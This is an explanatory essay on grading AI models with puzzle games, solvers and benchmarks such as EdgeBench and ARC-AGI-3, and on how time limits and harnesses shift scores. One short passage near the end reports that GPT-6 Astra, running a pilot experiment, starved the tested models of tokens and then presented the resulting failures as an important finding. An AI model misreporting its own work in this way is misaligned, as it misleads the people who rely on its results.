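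Of the models tested, all now old, o3-mini scored highest on the machine-learning tasks, with 0.65. The highest score on the classic problems was about 0.79. The higher score doesn't show that models were closer to human ability on the classic problems, because the two references are so different. Kaggle competitors may have spent a long time trying to beat each other, but nobody was competing to improve the researchers' programs. Li and colleagues call both references upper bounds, but a model could in principle beat either.

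*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, using specialised solvers and high-performing competition programs for two long-studied problems: planning the shortest round trip and choosing the order in which jobs pass through a series of machines. It tests agents both on writing a program from scratch and on improving existing code. An evaluator of puzzle games could test the same two skills separately by giving a model the players' records in one run and withholding them in another.

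### Solvers and chess engines

For some problems, software can find the best possible answer, so the reference score doesn't depend on human effort. Nick Lothian's *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes a test in which models assign employees to shifts. OR-Tools, a free optimisation program, calculates the best schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 relative to it.

The smallest schedules have 105 slots to fill and the largest have 3,360. The average score across all models was 81.5 on small schedules, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first overall, scored 100.0, 98.9 and 53.8. At every size, a score of 100 means the optimum, so the decline shows that the models got further from the best answer as the schedules grew. If the references had been human records, the decline could have meant that people had worked harder on the large schedules.

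However, this works only for problems that existing software can already solve. Such a test can measure how well a model plans, but the model can never find a better schedule than the one in the answer key. The score also doesn't show how a person would have done.

Chess engines provide a reference between a human record and a proven optimum. They play far better than people, but in most positions they estimate the best move rather than prove it. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested models on 559 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. A model solves a puzzle only if every move it gives matches the reference solution. The best of the inexpensive models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved about 55% of the puzzles. An engine such as Stockfish can also grade the moves that don't match, which distinguishes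 a slightly worse move from a blunder.

Lichess also gives each puzzle a difficulty rating based on how human solvers do, and the ratings in this test range from 400 to 2,800. Models solved fewer of the higher-rated puzzles. A similar rating for records in TIS-100 or Opus Magnum would be useful to evaluators. It would have to count the players who tried to beat a record and failed, but the leaderboards don't show them.

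## How far a score depends on time and tools, and what it predicts

Human records and models' results both depend on how much time went into them. More time can't improve a model's mark on a fixed-goal puzzle it has already solved, but a model with a working TIS-100 program can keep looking for one that takes fewer cycles. Someone has to decide when it stops, so a graded score measures the model together with its time limit and its harness. Wincon stopped each attempt after 10 to 45 minutes, and the models might have ranked differently if they'd had a day.

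### What extra hours are worth

*EdgeBench* (2026), a July study by the Seed research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, measured how much models gain from longer runs. It covers 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games. The models work as agents, which means that they run programs and act on the results without a person directing each step. An agent can test its work as often as it likes and can also submit it to a hidden judge, which sends back scores or comments. The researchers collected about 38,000 hours of this work, mostly from five models that each had three 12-hour runs at every task. These were the average best scores so far, out of 100:

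| Model | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 31.0 |

The order of the models stayed the same throughout, but GLM-5.1 with 12 hours did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with two hours. An evaluator who ignored the time limits when comparing those two results would wrongly rank GLM-5.1 above GPT-5.5.

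The averages closely follow a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub> / t)<sup>β</sup>)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S<sub>max</sub> is the score the curve approaches, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's 12-hour average. It also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, though only two models did the longest runs. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours alone, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

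*EdgeBench* explains the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task makes related parts easier. At first the agent has little to build on, and at the end it has little left to gain, so progress is fastest in between. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, this gives

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and solving the equation gives the curve above. The logarithm comes from an assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

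The log-sigmoid's fit is limited evidence for this theory, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Their typical errors were 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line against the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.717. The smooth curve also appears only in averages over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then jump, so the formula would poorly predict when a model will improve a particular Opus Magnum machine.

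A time limit can decide which of two models ranks higher. In an invented example where β is 1 for both, model A approaches a score of 60 and gets halfway there in one hour, while model B approaches 90 but takes four hours to get halfway.

| Time allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 hours | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 12 hours | 55.4 | 67.5 |

Model A wins any test shorter than five hours and loses any longer one. An evaluator could publish scores at several time limits instead of choosing one.

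A score also depends on whether the agent works continuously. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break. When the researchers split the 12 hours into six two-hour attempts and kept the best result, it averaged 36.1. So the model was learning from its earlier work, and restarting it every two hours will lower its score.

Scores also depended on how much text a model could take in at once. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve when its limit was a million tokens rather than 200,000. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 had the million-token limit and GPT-5.5 had a limit of 256,000. Opus 4.8 finished only 2.9 points ahead, so much of its lead may come from its higher limit.

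### The same model at 30% and 100%

Fixed-goal games have the same problem. In July 2026, companies and evaluators published very different scores for the same models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that rewards players for using few actions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model, a record at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%.

OpenAI investigated and blamed the official harness. After every action, the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score nearly tripled,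 and the model produced a sixth as much text.

NVIDIA then combined Claude Opus 5 with Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a harness NVIDIA had first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO keeps a memory across sessions, and a supervisor redirects the model when it gets stuck. With AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

Some of these figures come from the 25 public games and others from the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its official tests. ARC Prize doesn't say on its Opus 5 page which set the 30.16% covers, but since it is an official score, it should be the semi-private set.

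| Model | Harness | Games | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 55 semi-private | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 25 public | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | 25 public | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 55 semi-private | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | 25 public | 100% | NVIDIA |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official | 55 semi-private | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
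| GPT-6 Astra | Official, with reasoning kept | 55 semi-private | 98.6% | ARC Prize |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol had played the easier public games. On the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If that ratio also held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. The ratio might well be different with those settings, but the published figures don't show that Sol was ahead.

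The rise from 30% to 100% for Opus 5 is also hard to interpret, because the games, the reasoning setting and the harness all changed. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO. Opus 5 also completed all 183 public levels with another harness, VISTA, taking 7,542 actions compared with 6,624 with AVO, so features unique to AVO can't have been essential.

The September results for GPT-6 Astra are much better evidence, since ARC Prize ran the same model at the same effort on the same games. Keeping the reasoning raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the setup that carries its state forward. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% on this setup with Sol's 7.8% on the plain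 one. The fair comparison is between their scores on the plain setup, where Astra's 62.7% is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

The harness can also change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the plain harness, but Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100% when the harness kept the model's reasoning.

François Chollet, the test's creator, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that evaluators may not use a harness built for the benchmark or one containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reported. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the evaluator reports them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from a plain harness, which measure how models do with the same minimal help, and scores that measure what each model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Most customers would care more about the second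 kind, since they don't have to switch off a model's memory.

### Playing the game or writing a program that searches

A harness that lets a model run code raises a further difficulty, because the model might submit an excellent program without having worked out why it is fast. Suppose a model is trying to speed up a working TIS-100 program. It could find a node that spends a cycle waiting and rewrite that node. Or it could write a script that swaps lines and moves code between nodes, runs every variant, and keeps the fastest that works. If the simulator took a millisecond per variant, the script could try 2.7 million of them in 45 minutes.

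Models already do something similar on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against the moves it has seen so far, and uses it to plan its next moves. Schema reached 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are slightly inflated, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and the better result counted.

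ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra build its own tools when it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the real game, so a model with an accurate copy of the game can try thousands of sequences in the copy without affecting its score, then play the shortest one that works. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined work of the model and its tools.

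Programs don't fully explain high scores, though. VISTA and AVO were designed around direct play and still completed every public level. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 contest entry that ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, but Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together.

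Whether a search program should count depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In the AtCoder contests behind *ALE-Bench*, human contestants also have to write good search programs. Forbidding programming would make little sense in a test based on a programming game. An engineer who needs a cheaper bridge truss won't mind if a script finds the design.

A solution found by blind search is poor evidence that a model understands machines better than the players do, and comparing it with the work of players who built by hand is uneven. The evaluator could allow search programs, publish how many candidates each one tried, and repeat the test with only a small number of simulator runs. If a model did well only in the unrestricted test, much of its success would probably come from computing power.

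### What a high score predicts

*EdgeBench* offers some evidence that models that do better at games also do better at other work. The five models rank in the same order on its eight games as on its 19 professional tasks, which come from fields such as finance and law. The correlation between the two sets of average scores is about 0.91. Average scores on the 19 optimisation tasks, which are closer to open-ended puzzle games, have a correlation of about 0.88 with those on the professional tasks.

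With only five models, these correlations are uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for the first of them runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The game scores also failed to reflect at least one large difference in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 and GLM-5.1 scored 24.6. On the games they scored 29.0 and 29.3.

NVIDIA makes a different argument for transfer, that the machinery for sustained work carries over between very different tasks. Before it played ARC-AGI-3, AVO had worked for seven days on a program for graphics chips, tried over 500 directions, and ended with versions up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. The claim is plausible for the harness, but AVO's results don't show whether a model that does well at one task will do well at the other.

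GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.1 in the TIS-100 test, with a record proximity of 78.0 against 70.2, but it scores lower on two programming indices. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into indices, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering index by 167 to 164. Astra leads in mathematics and overall. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 also leads the coding index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, by 70 to 67.

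On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra and its predecessor both scored 61, although Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3. Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge tasks but worse on some others, including banking support and scientific programming.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on work that Epoch AI's employees regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score at 65%, although Astra was ahead on TIS-100.

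The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Game results and work results can differ widely. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter that announced this work, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. They also concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch AI's work.

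Newer models did not change that verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although they score nearly the same on Epoch AI's general index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

A good score in Opus Magnum requires revising first attempts repeatedly, and models can do this under the right conditions. In one *EdgeBench* task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them raised its best score by 0.1 points or more, but together those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see which part was limiting its score.

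A research plan has no such number. Epoch AI considers long software projects, by contrast, well suited to step-by-step improvement because their goals are so precise. Puzzle games may therefore predict how well a model improves something a computer can score, such as the speed of a program, but be of little use for predicting whether it will notice that its own experiment is flawed. Evaluators could test this by giving models the same research task twice, once with a grade after each draft and once without.

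Neither Wincon's TIS-100 results nor the published percentages for Opus Magnum include a measured correlation with performance on any other kind of work. Measuring one would require running the same models on the puzzles and the other work, with similar time and tools. With Wincon's sixteen models, a correlation would have to be at least 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even a high correlation could arise simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. The more useful test is whether how close a model's solutions come to the record predicts its performance at work better than the number of puzzles it solves. If so, grading the solutions adds predictive information that counting them does not.
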